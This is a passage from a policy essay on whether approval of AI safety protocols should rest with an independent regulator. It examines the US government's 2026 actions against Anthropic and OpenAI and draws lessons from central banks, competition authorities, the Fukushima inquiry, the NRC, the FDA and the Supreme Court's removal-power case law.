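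Some people therefore saw the June order as retaliation. The evidence for this is circumstantial, and some of it suggests otherwise. The warning came from Amazon, two of the president's most senior officials pushed to restore access, and the episode lasted less than three weeks. Personal hostility may still have made officials quicker to believe the worst about Anthropic's safeguards. Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably conclude that animosity played a part, but he bases his argument on the lack of a trusted process, which seems the right choice. A written finding that an outside expert could check would have made the motive matter much less.

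### Bargaining instead of an appeal

Lutnick explained in his letter how Anthropic could apply for a licence. The application would go to the department that had just imposed the requirement, which was to last "until further notice". None of the accounts describes a hearing beforehand or an appeal to anyone outside the department.

Courts could in theory review the directive. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, brought the first challenge on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded every possible source of legal authority. It relied partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before the executive makes decisions of great economic or political importance. It is also unsettled whether a foreigner's prompt to a model on an American server involves an export, since the software stays in the United States.

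Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. A company in Anthropic's position would have good reason to negotiate even if it expected to win in court, because its main product could be off the market for months before a judgment. Anthropic had also filed confidentially to go public a few weeks before the order.

The government got more from the negotiations than a repair to Fable 5. In his letter withdrawing the controls, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for its current and future models. An emergency order about one jailbreak had thus led to commitments covering future models. Such commitments may be sensible, but an approving body with no fixed limits on what it can ask for could extract very different ones in the same way.

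### OpenAI changes a launch on request

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5. It had already shown the government its plans and the models' abilities. At the government's request, it released the models only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. The US institute had only a peripheral role in either the delay or the approval, according to Transformer.

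Washington's treatment of OpenAI was gentler than its order against Anthropic, but that does not prove favouritism. OpenAI could change its plans before customers depended on the product, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a model that it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Early intervention does less damage, which is one of the better arguments for reviewing models before release.

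It also leaves less to challenge. OpenAI described a request, with no licence requirement or threatened penalty, so it was legally free to refuse. But it may not have felt free to do so, since the government had forced a competitor's newest models offline two weeks earlier. The Center for American Progress sees the Anthropic order as an implicit threat to every developer. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that a supposedly voluntary programme had become involuntary preapproval. Axios' *AI+ Government* had already described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

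Altman's own complaint was narrower. He thought extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but disliked "the government picking the customers". Limiting early access can be a sound safety measure, and an approving body might well make it a condition of approval. But early access to a powerful model is valuable, so officials who choose the recipients can use it to do favours. A body with this power would need published criteria for choosing recipients.

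### The order that ruled out licensing

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any such control. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), allows developers to voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. It directed officials to develop classified tests of cyber abilities and a framework for deciding which models the scheme covered.

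The 30-day period was a product of lobbying. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports the industry's argument that a longer review would slow releases. Companies did nothing improper by making that case, but as a result testers may have a third of the time the draft offered, for reasons that have little to do with how long a good test takes.

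Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have imposed either without a statute. But NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the same section lays the groundwork for a mandatory system, because it calls for a government benchmark that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

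An official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the framework was ready by its deadline of 1 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that officials went over it with selected companies on 4 August, while companies that weren't invited still didn't know what it contained. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the industry had objected to a draft, and that nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the final version. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way.

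CBS News had reported in September that the framework was unpublished, and it was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed things outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether developers could share models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments. It was also unclear how a company became a trusted partner, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described a place in the programme as one of the most sought-after in corporate America.

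Some secrecy is justified, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to pass them, and the questions might also teach attackers something. But this reason for hiding the tests hardly applies to the rules on who decides, how long they have and what a company can do if it disagrees. The Next Web objects that companies cannot publicly evaluate or challenge a review with undisclosed thresholds. Nolan (2026) also reports critics' fears that the government is quietly choosing who gets a head start, which is a further grievance for smaller developers.

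### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring models for dangerous behaviour, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and oversight by a committee of each company's board.

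Trump accurately called this "self-policing". The Accord resembles the company's part of Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, but it has no regulator to approve and enforce the rules.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton heads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). At its first meeting in October it commissioned a report on risks from cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control over models. It also told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

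The Force put Emil Michael in charge of setting up incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The work was overdue, because the August framework had no process for reporting incidents publicly. But Michael had called Amodei a liar, and Anthropic would now have to disclose its failures through a system he designed. He may run it fairly, but a body with ordinary conflict-of-interest rules would probably have picked someone else.

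On 3 December, administration officials and the six companies agreed on dates. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the later date. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the December date as a deadline set by the Force, whereas the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* presents it as something the companies agreed to. The difference would matter if a company missed that date, since the statement as reported mentions no penalty. It also does not explain what happens if an auditor finds a model unsafe.

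### Pressure to block and pressure to release

In June, Jassy's call about another company's product set off the order to block it. People who worry about political influence over AI approvals usually imagine a company pressing officials to approve its own product. Jassy may have done what a responsible executive should do with a serious security finding. An approving body would want such reports, but it would have to log them, have its own staff verify them and let the accused developer respond, because a less scrupulous executive could use a report to block a rival's product.

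The pressure to release the models is less well documented and may have been just as important. Officials published no evidence that the jailbreak had become harmless by 30 June. Anthropic may have fixed it, the danger may never have justified a shutdown, or the drawbacks of keeping the models offline may have become too great. The public cannot judge the decision without knowing which explanation is true.

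Direct executive control had the advantage of speed. The government went from a warning to a binding order in about a day, and a commission that had to assemble its members and give notice might have taken much longer. Rasser would give a statutory agency a 72-hour emergency review, followed by a temporary order and a written determination within 30 days. That timetable might not have brought Fable 5 back sooner, because the shutdown lasted only 18 days. The proposal's more likely benefits are a written explanation at the end and a milder remedy, since Rasser suggests a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak.

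An independent approving body would not by itself have prevented the June order. Lutnick used export controls, and he could still have used them if a commission had approved Fable 5 the week before. Even if Congress created a well-protected body, a president who disliked its approvals could bypass it. The Center for American Progress proposes that any restriction on an AI model should be subject to disclosure and judicial review "regardless of the authority used". A statute on approvals would need a similar provision to keep the decision with the body it created.

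## Do regulators decide better when politicians cannot direct them?

A statute that prevented a president from controlling approvals would be worth having only if the approving body made better decisions than the president would. Economists have a well-developed argument for expecting this in monetary policy, and it helped persuade many governments to give up control of interest rates. Other scholars have extended the argument to the regulation of power companies, banks and mergers. How well it extends to AI depends on premises that are easy to overlook.

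### The argument from commitment

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that a government that always picks the best policy for its current situation often does worse than one that sticks to a rule, even if it is well informed and everybody agrees on its aims. People act on what they expect the government to do later, and a government that decides afresh each time doesn't take this into account.

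Their simplest example is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, it is worth paying for dams to protect them. People who understand this build there, and the government then provides the dams. A refusal to build dams would have kept them away only if they had believed it.

Inflation works in a similar way. In the paper's model, unemployment falls below its natural rate in proportion to how far inflation exceeds what people expected, so a government can reduce unemployment by creating unexpected inflation. But people learn to expect this, and the country ends up with high inflation and the same unemployment as before.

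The general version has two periods. People make choices x₁ and x₂, the government sets policies π₁ and π₂, and all four affect social welfare, S. When the government chooses π₂, x₁ has already happened, so the government treats it as fixed. The best plan would have taken one more term into account:

∂X₁/∂π₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂x₁)

Here the functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people choose. The part before the bracket measures how strongly people's early choices respond to the policy they expect later. The bracket measures how much those early choices matter to society, both directly and through later choices. If either is zero, deciding case by case does no harm.

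This could apply to an AI release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model brings benefits worth 10 but does expected harm of 6 if its developer neglected safeguards during development. The safeguards would have cost 2 and cut the expected harm to 1, but nobody can add them afterwards. An official who first sees the finished model will approve it, because approval yields a net benefit of 4 and refusal yields nothing. A developer that foresees this and bears none of the harm will skip the safeguards, and society gets 4. If the developer had been certain that the official would refuse a model without safeguards, it would have built them and society would have got 7.

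In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, the political scientist Giandomenico Majone (1998) applies this reasoning to regulation. He argues that democratic leaders have little reason to adopt policies that succeed only after the next election, and that no legislature can bind the one that follows it. For example, once a company has paid for a waterworks, politicians can please voters by forcing its prices below cost, and investors who foresee this will not build the next one. Some economic historians think this is why nearly thirty US states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, replacing regulation by city governments. Majone proposes delegating such decisions to officials who do not face elections.

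Short terms and weak commitments are different problems, though Majone treats them together. Kydland and Prescott write that the failure they describe "is not due to myopia". A president with a longer term might care more about later harm, but developers would still expect him to approve a finished model.

### Do the premises fit AI?

The commitment problem arises only if developers' early choices depend on the decision they expect from the regulator, and some surely do. A company decides long before release how well to protect its model from theft and which dangerous abilities to train out of it. But it can add other safeguards late, such as the ones that blocked cybersecurity tasks in Anthropic's Fable 5. Fear of lawsuits or lost customers also gives it reasons to be careful, whatever the regulator does. The commitment problem is therefore most serious for precautions that are slow or expensive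 to add at the end.

The case for independence also depends on officials being tempted to approve a model once it exists. They often will be, because the training money is already spent, customers are waiting and a foreign rival may be about to release something similar. But the two US interventions of June 2026 favored restriction, at least at first. A jailbreak could cause a cyberattack within weeks, while the same leaders were still in office to take the blame. Leaders facing dangers like that may be tempted to overreact and then back down. They are more tempted to be lenient when the harm is slow, or when nobody could trace it to a particular approval.

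Kydland and Prescott also assume that society agrees on its aims, and this is where their argument fits AI least well. Nearly everyone would prefer low inflation to high inflation if unemployment were the same, but people disagree about how much risk from AI is worth accepting for faster progress. A president who approves a model because he sincerely values speed may be wrong, but he is not breaking a commitment he would like to keep, so an argument about helping leaders keep their commitments does not apply to him.

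Delegation also has to bind the government to some extent. Majone admits that it never binds completely, since a majority can change almost any statute. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, was a model of independence, but Chancellor Kohl still imposed immediate monetary union with East Germany in 1990, which the bank's president vocally opposed. The bank responded with high interest rates. An AI body would have no comparable response if a president used export controls to block a model it had approved.

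Finally, the officials given the power must use it for the purpose the government intended. Economists addressed this by recommending a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. Independence alone does not ensure that officials will pursue the intended purpose. If a president filled a protected commission with people who thought AI risks were exaggerated, the statute would shield their lenient decisions from the next president.

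Kydland and Prescott themselves argued for rules, and an independent body is only one way to approximate a rule. AEI's *Responding to the erosion of independent regulation* argues that specific mandates and rules that stay fixed for a set period can partly replace protection from removal. For example, a legislature could fix a minimum set of tests for two years at a time. Those tests would bind a president's appointees as well as independent ones, but they could cover only dangers that somebody already knows how to measure.

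### Central banks

The best-known evidence comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which compared sixteen OECD countries. Politically controlled central banks were more likely to follow policies that led to high and variable inflation. The inflation averages cover 1955 to 1988, according to Mankiw's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*. Alesina and Summers found little sign that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates, so independence appeared to reduce inflation without worsening any of these.

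The sample of sixteen countries is small, and the countries differed in more than their central bank laws. Voters who hate inflation may elect governments that both keep it low and give the central bank its independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly suggests that such studies found only the immediate reason for low inflation and missed the underlying one. It also reports doubts about how researchers turned legal provisions into scores, and criticizes some samples for mixing years of fixed and floating exchange rates, under which central banks behave quite differently.

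Studies of central bank independence and inflation that included developing countries had "more equivocal results", according to VoxEU's *Central bank independence and transparency*. The research paper *Central Bank Independence and Transparency* tried to isolate cause and effect by following countries over time and by using instrumental variables, a technique that looks for variation in independence that inflation did not cause. It still found an association between independence and lower inflation, but it also found that independence had increased mostly in more democratic countries and in those with high past inflation, so the countries where it increased were not a random selection.

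In *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) compared inflation before and after reforms that made central banks more independent. They grouped countries by how tightly institutions such as legislatures and courts constrained their leaders. Inflation fell mainly in countries with intermediate constraints. Where constraints were strong, policy was already fairly good. British inflation was low before the Bank of England became independent in 1998. Where constraints were weak, leaders could generally ignore the new law. In Zimbabwe, a 1995 act gave the central bank more autonomy but did little to restrain the government's monetary policy. Acemoglu and colleagues warn against strong conclusions, because governments often reformed the bank as part of a larger package. In Argentina, inflation was already falling before the reform.

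It is hard to say where a body that approves AI safety protocols would fall on this scale. The United States has strong courts and an elected legislature, which suggests a small benefit from independence. But in the June decisions about AI models, hardly anything constrained the president's officials. For AI, American institutions may currently be closer to the middle of the scale than their general reputation suggests.

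The same paper describes a "seesaw effect", in which a government that loses one tool for rewarding supporters may use another more heavily. In Colombia, after the central bank became independent in 1991, inflation fell but government spending rose as a share of the economy. The paper's results are less robust for spending than for inflation. If the effect is real, a president who could no longer control approvals might instead reward or punish AI companies through government contracts or export licences.

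Central banks are an unusually easy case for independence because they have a few instruments and one main target, and anyone can look up the inflation rate. A body that approves AI safety protocols would have no comparable figure. A year without a disaster could mean that its decisions were good, unnecessary, or lucky.

### Competition authorities and bank supervisors

Competition authorities, which review mergers and pursue cartels, are a closer comparison because they judge individual companies. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016) covers these authorities in 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014. It compares a score for each authority's legal independence from politicians with a trade publication's annual rating of one to five stars. The ratings combine a survey of lawyers, economists and other users with the editors' own judgement.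 They are supposed to reflect how well an authority investigates and reasons, regardless of how the economy performs.

Authorities with more independence received better ratings. One extra point of independence was associated with an increase of 0.76 on the study's underlying quality scale (standard error 0.24), after controlling for staff numbers, legal powers, experience and the general effectiveness of the country's government. Doubling the competition staff was associated with an increase of about 0.6. Independence seems to help, but understaffing an independent body could cancel much of the benefit.

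Only about one in seven of the experts approached for the ratings answered the survey, and many of them represent companies before the authorities they rate. The study also observed existing authorities rather than experimentally changing their independence. Some authorities don't fit the pattern. Germany's Federal Cartel Office rose from four stars to five with one of the lower independence scores (about −1.4), while Mexico's commission stayed at three stars with the highest score (about 2.2 after 2013).

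Bank supervisors provide a larger sample. A World Bank article summarizes a 2025 study by Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth of more than 2,500 banks in 69 countries. Their index of supervisors' independence covers how a country appoints and removes the head of its supervisor, whether the supervisor sets its own technical rules, and who controls its budget. Banks under more independent supervisors had fewer bad loans. This was true of large and small banks, state-owned and private banks, and banks with and without politically connected board members.

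This study is probably the best statistical parallel for AI approvals. Politicians have a reason to want easy credit before an election, and the losses appear later. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* gives bank regulation as one of three examples of Kydland and Prescott's problem. The study used instrumental variables to rule out reverse causation, which works only if the instruments are valid. It also found a statistically weaker relationship in crises, when political pressure is presumably strongest. Independence could backfire where supervisors were very powerful, possibly because the banks had captured them.

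*Making regulatory agencies independent is not always a recipe for better decision-making* (Jordana and Rosas, 2014) studied banking regulators in 81 countries and concluded that the benefits of independence depend largely on the political context. All these studies measure legal independence, because laws are easier to score than behaviour. But *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) notes that legal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a regulator to be independent in practice. The German score may be an example, since the Cartel Office has long been willing to refuse mergers that ministers wanted.

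### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan's nuclear regulator before 2011, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), supervised TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima plant. NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. That ministry was also responsible for promoting the nuclear industry, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2012), a party-political outlet that summarized the parliamentary inquiry into the Fukushima accident.

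The ten-member inquiry held 900 hours of hearings. It called the relationship between NISA and TEPCO "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. The regulators and the company both knew that a tsunami could flood the backup electricity supply. Scientific American reports that regulators also knew the plant needed structural reinforcement to meet new guidelines, but left the operator to act on its own initiative. The inquiry also found that NISA had given in to lobbying by the utilities' federation over new radiation recommendations, according to GEPR (2012), an energy policy site.

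The inquiry, as quoted in beSpacific's *Report*, blamed "the organizational and regulatory systems" more than any individual's incompetence. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also blamed Japanese habits such as reluctance to question authority, and World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* (2012) featured that explanation most prominently. GEPR objects that if national character were the cause, reactors in other countries would count as safe. The institutional explanation is more convincing, and it is also more useful because governments can change institutions.

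The inquiry into the Fukushima accident described collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO, so the pressure on regulators came from the industry as well as the government. Its findings therefore do not prove that independence from ministers would have prevented the accident. A commission outside the ministry that still relied on the utilities for its expertise might have been just as weak.

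In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its members with parliament's consent. In November 2024 the commission refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because the operator could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was the first refusal under the stricter standards that followed the Fukushima accident, and NISA probably would not have made the same decision. But the accident, which forced more than 100,000 people from their homes, had also changed the safety standards and public opinion, so we cannot tell how much of the regulator's greater strictness came from its legal position.

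The US and UK AI institutes sit inside ministries with a conflict of purpose similar to the one in Japan. The US institute belongs to a department that promotes American business, and the UK institute to one that promotes British technology. Either government could remove that conflict before an accident by giving approvals to a body with no duty to help the industry grow. Japanese officials badly neglected a danger they knew about and understood, and AI officials would often face dangers that are harder to recognize.

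### The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Congress had dealt with the same conflict in 1974. It abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its regulatory role to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's five commissioners serve five-year terms, no more than three can belong to one party, and the statute allows their removal only for cause. On paper, the NRC resembles the independent commission some people want for AI.

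In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (NRC). He directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations, decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider how it estimates harm from low doses of radiation, and weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power. Three weeks later Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said Trump had acted without cause.

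The case for reform was serious. Critics had complained for decades that the NRC took too long and gave too little thought to the harm done by the coal and gas plants that kept running in place of new reactors. Independence can protect excessive caution as well as justified caution, and an AI commission could become slow in the same way. A deadline also leaves the commission free to decide either way. The instruction on radiation is harder to defend, because it pushed the commission towards a particular answer to a scientific question.

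Hanson's dismissal did not come with a charge that he had neglected his duties, and it told the remaining commissioners that their own terms might be no safer. It is too early to know whether the NRC's safety decisions have become worse, and accidents are so rare that a decline might not be visible for many years. The case is better evidence about how long formal protection lasts than about how well protected officials decide. For about fifty years presidents largely respected the NRC's position, and then one of them gave it detailed instructions and removed a member within a month. (Whether a president may lawfully remove such a commissioner is part of the dispute behind *Slaughter*.)

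### A drug agency without legal protection

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the hardest case for supporters of independent commissions to explain. Drug companies and politicians have generally treated its decisions as its own, even though it is an executive agency inside the health department and its commissioner has no fixed term and can be dismissed by the president at will. It also does almost exactly what a body approving AI safety protocols would do, since no company may sell a new drug until the FDA has accepted the evidence that it is safe and effective.

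Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) attributes this to the agency's standing with doctors, scientists, Congress and the public. The most famous episode began in 1960, when an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide despite repeated pressure from its American distributor. The drug was later found to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mainly in countries that had allowed it. After that, a politician who overruled the agency's scientists risked being blamed for a similar disaster.

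The protection failed in the case of Plan B, an emergency contraceptive. In December 2003 the FDA's outside advisers voted 23 to 4 to let women buy it without a prescription, but the agency's managers refused the application in May 2004. In 2005 congressional auditors called the handling of that refusal unusual. If this was political pressure, it operated inside the agency and left no public order.

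In December 2011, the FDA was ready to remove the remaining age limit on one version of the drug, but Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius ordered it to keep the limit. This was apparently the first time a health secretary had publicly overruled the agency on a drug approval. Sebelius argued that the company had not studied enough of the youngest girls who might use the drug. The FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, publicly disagreed. In April 2013, federal judge Edward Korman found that Sebelius had acted for political reasons and ordered the government to lift the restrictions. The FDA approved unrestricted sales that June.

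Sebelius belonged to a Democratic administration and the earlier refusal came under a Republican one, so interference occurred under both parties. Both disputes concerned sex and teenagers, about which voters have strong opinions, and the FDA approved thousands of less controversial products without a similar fight. Releases of the most capable AI models would attract more attention than an ordinary drug, so decisions about them would probably resemble the Plan B disputes more than routine drug approvals.

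Reputation would not help a new body much in its early years. The FDA had existed for over half a century before thalidomide, and then the harm in other countries proved it right. If an AI body refused a dangerous model and no developer released it anywhere, the public would never see the harm the refusal had prevented. Court review would also be slow. Eighteen months passed between Sebelius's order and unrestricted sales, and an AI model can be out of date sooner than that. The courts would need an expedited procedure to be much use to a company or the body.

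The FDA's record still counts against the view that only a protected commission can make honest decisions. Commissioner Margaret Hamburg could be dismissed at any time and disagreed in public anyway. Her agency published its reasoning, its outside advisers voted in public, and its professional audience could tell when a decision did not match the evidence. An AI approving body could have the first two safeguards from the start.

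### Who should decide how much risk to accept?

Critics of independent regulators argue that these bodies let experts make choices that belong to voters. Majone quotes one critic of the American commissions who complained that they put "the voice of the expert" in place of "the voice of the people". This is a serious objection in the case of AI. Whether a safeguard will stop a skilled attacker is mostly a technical question, but engineers have no special authority to decide whether better medical research is worth a small chance of a major attack, because that depends on values.

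A legislature could set the acceptable level of risk and let the body judge whether a protocol meets it. But when officials cannot measure a risk precisely, they have to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, which is also partly a value judgment.

Majone accepts that elected politicians should settle the conflicts that arise when a regulator's decision has large effects outside its field. He wants them to do so openly, through a procedure that is neither too easy nor too difficult. Nobody will believe a regulator is independent if a minister can overrule it without consequences, but it loses legitimacy if overruling it is almost impossible. He thinks the European Central Bank is too well protected from political control, because changing its status generally requires every member state to agree to a treaty amendment.

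German merger law is his example of a reasonable balance. If the Cartel Office refuses a merger, the companies can ask the economics minister to allow it for the sake of the wider economy. The minister must start from the office's findings and get an opinion from another independent body, the Monopoly Commission. Ministers seldom use this power. One used it to let Daimler-Benz take over the aerospace company MBB, and everyone could see that the minister had made the decision.

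A similar rule for AI should probably make it harder for a minister to allow the release of a model the body has refused than to block one it has approved. A minister can later lift a mistaken block, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for download. Such a rule would also make it easier for politicians to use a block to punish a company, so a block would need to expire unless the minister publicly justified it.

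Requiring regulators to give reasons for their decisions matters more here than requiring them to report to politicians. Majone calls a duty to give reasons the simplest and most effective way to make a regulator accountable, because courts, other experts and the public can then test its decisions. In the study of competition authorities, formal duties to answer to politicians were associated with slightly lower ratings, by 0.70 on the quality scale (standard error 0.34). That result is only just statistically significant, and voters may reasonably want accountability even if it does not improve regulators' work.

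The public may not see a decision as more democratic simply because the White House made it. Feinstein (2024) ran experiments in which people read short accounts of agency decisions. Presidential involvement did not make the decisions seem more accountable, and neither did agency independence. The experiments measured only how accountable the decisions seemed, however, and voters can still remove a president.

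Carrigan and Poole (2015) describe a trade-off in which independence brings stability and deeper expertise but may reduce accountability and transparency and increase the risk of capture. Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. Majone found that European regulators in the 1990s were often both less independent and less accountable than American ones, because governments interfered informally and the regulators had few duties to explain themselves. He reports that the first head of England's river regulator resigned, allegedly because a minister had pressed the regulator to be lenient with a textile firm near his constituency without taking responsibility for the decision.

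### Coordination, money and influence

Security agencies have information that an approving body would need. They may know that a foreign government is trying to steal a particular model, or that a software flaw the model can find affects a military system. The body would make worse decisions if it refused to consult them, but consulting them does not require letting them decide. The agencies could submit classified advice by a deadline, and the body could record that it received the advice and whether it followed it. If the president then overruled the body on security grounds, a legislative committee could see the classified part of the president's reasons.

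The more difficult objection is that politicians may neglect a body they cannot control. It might have formal power but too few staff to use it, and ministers might stop telling it about their plans. Evidence from bank supervision is somewhat reassuring, since Fraccaroli and his co-authors found larger benefits from independence where the supervisor was part of the central bank. A central bank usually has money, prestige and regular contact with ministers as well as legal protection. This suggests a new AI body might do better inside a strong independent institution than alone, although no existing institution is an obvious host.

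Supporters of close ties to government can point to the UK institute's influence. Staff who can talk directly to the prime minister's office can presumably get a warning heard quickly, which is an advantage in a field that changes every few months.

Comparing the British and US institutes reveals little about independence, because both are offices within ministries, and the British one's larger budget and staff could explain much of its success. Finding vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models required skilled testers with access to them. The prime minister's support may have helped the British institute hire those testers and get that access, but it cannot explain why the tests were good.

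Being inside government does not guarantee influence either, as the US institute's small part in the order against Anthropic showed. Transformer also doubts that the United States could simply copy the British arrangement, partly because the two governments work differently.

A country could keep its institute close to the centre of government, to test models and warn ministers, and give the power of approval to a separate, independent body that must publish its reasons. The institute would send its findings to both ministers and that body. Ministers could dispute a finding in public but could not withhold it from the body.

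## Can the US Congress still create an independent commission for AI?

Congress can still create an AI commission with several members, fixed terms and seats for both parties. But if the commission's approvals have legal force, Congress now almost certainly cannot stop a president from dismissing its members at will. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* ended protection against dismissal without cause at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The Court's reasoning covers most federal bodies that tell companies what they may do.

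### The law before 2026

The Constitution sets out how presidents appoint senior officials but, apart from impeachment, has no rule on dismissing them. The Supreme Court first dealt with this gap at length in *Myers v. United States* (1926). President Wilson had fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 statute required. Chief Justice Taft, a former president, held the requirement invalid. He reasoned that a president needs subordinates to help carry out his duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, so he must be able to dismiss those he no longer trusts.

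*Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) made an exception. President Roosevelt asked William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, to resign, and when Humphrey refused, Roosevelt fired him without citing any of the three faults for which the statute allowed removal. Humphrey soon died, his executor sued for back pay, and the Court unanimously ruled for the executor. It described the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", meaning that commissioners filled in the details of Congress's rules and heard cases. On this view, commissioners used none of the president's executive power, so Congress could protect them from being fired at will. Congress later created dozens of agencies on that understanding.

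The Court later narrowed the exception. In 1988 it conceded that the FTC's 1935 powers would by then have counted as at least partly executive. In 2010 it struck down two layers of protection from removal at a board that oversees auditors. *Seila Law* (2020) ended for-cause protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Chief Justice Roberts suggested in that case that Congress could fix the problem by turning the bureau into a multi-member commission. Anyone drafting an AI commission in the next six years could reasonably have relied on that suggestion.

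### The dismissals at the FTC

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the FTC had three Democratic members and two Republicans. He named a new chair, and the old one, Lina Khan, left the commission, as is customary. In March he dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He wrote that they were out of step with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of any fault. Slaughter won in the district court, which barred officials from interfering with her work, but the Supreme Court suspended that order and took the case before the appeals court had decided it.

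Trump removed the opposition at the FTC when he dismissed its Democratic commissioners. He did not need to do this to win votes, because his nominee for Khan's seat was already before the Senate and confirmation would have given Republicans three of the five seats. Minority commissioners cannot block a decision, but they can read the file, question the staff and publish a dissent. At an AI commission, a published dissent might be the only way for outsiders to learn that the technical staff had advised against an approval.

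Six justices upheld Slaughter's dismissal. Roberts began with the Constitution's clause that vests "the executive Power" in a president. He reasoned that officials who use that power are the president's assistants, and that they stay accountable to the president only if he can dismiss them. Roberts also relied on the First Congress, which assumed the president already had the power to dismiss officials when it wrote the law on the first departments in 1789.

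Roberts then wrote that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own hearings, or sues in federal court. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, except for agencies that exercise no executive power.

A body that approved AI safety protocols would have trouble escaping this reasoning. Refusing a protocol would be a binding decision about a particular company, like those the FTC makes in its hearings. The body would probably also write rules on what a protocol must contain. Congress could leave out the power to sue, but the power to refuse protocols would look executive on its own. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similar powers, and the dissent lists it among the agencies the ruling is likely to change. Christopher Hanson, who was dismissed from that commission, would now have a weak case against his dismissal.

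Roberts also argued that voters can assign blame only when a president is in charge. The AI interventions of that month do not fit this argument well, because everyone who helped to restrict Anthropic's models answered to the president, yet outsiders still could not tell who had made the decision.

### The dissent and a warning from the majority's side

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, answered that because the Constitution is silent on dismissal, the matter is left to Congress. She argued that the debate of 1789 was about whether the Senate had to consent to a dismissal, and did not settle whether Congress could limit the grounds for one. Congress had protected commissioners from dismissal without cause since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents had accepted this. She also argued that Congress gave commissions so much power because it expected them to be independent.

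Her reading of 1789 seems stronger, since the clause Congress passed only assumed that a president could remove the secretary of foreign affairs. Roberts replied that Congress cannot limit a power that comes from the Constitution, just as it cannot limit the pardon power. That answers her only if the Constitution grants an unlimited power of removal, which is the point in dispute. But anyone drafting a law has to follow the majority's view.

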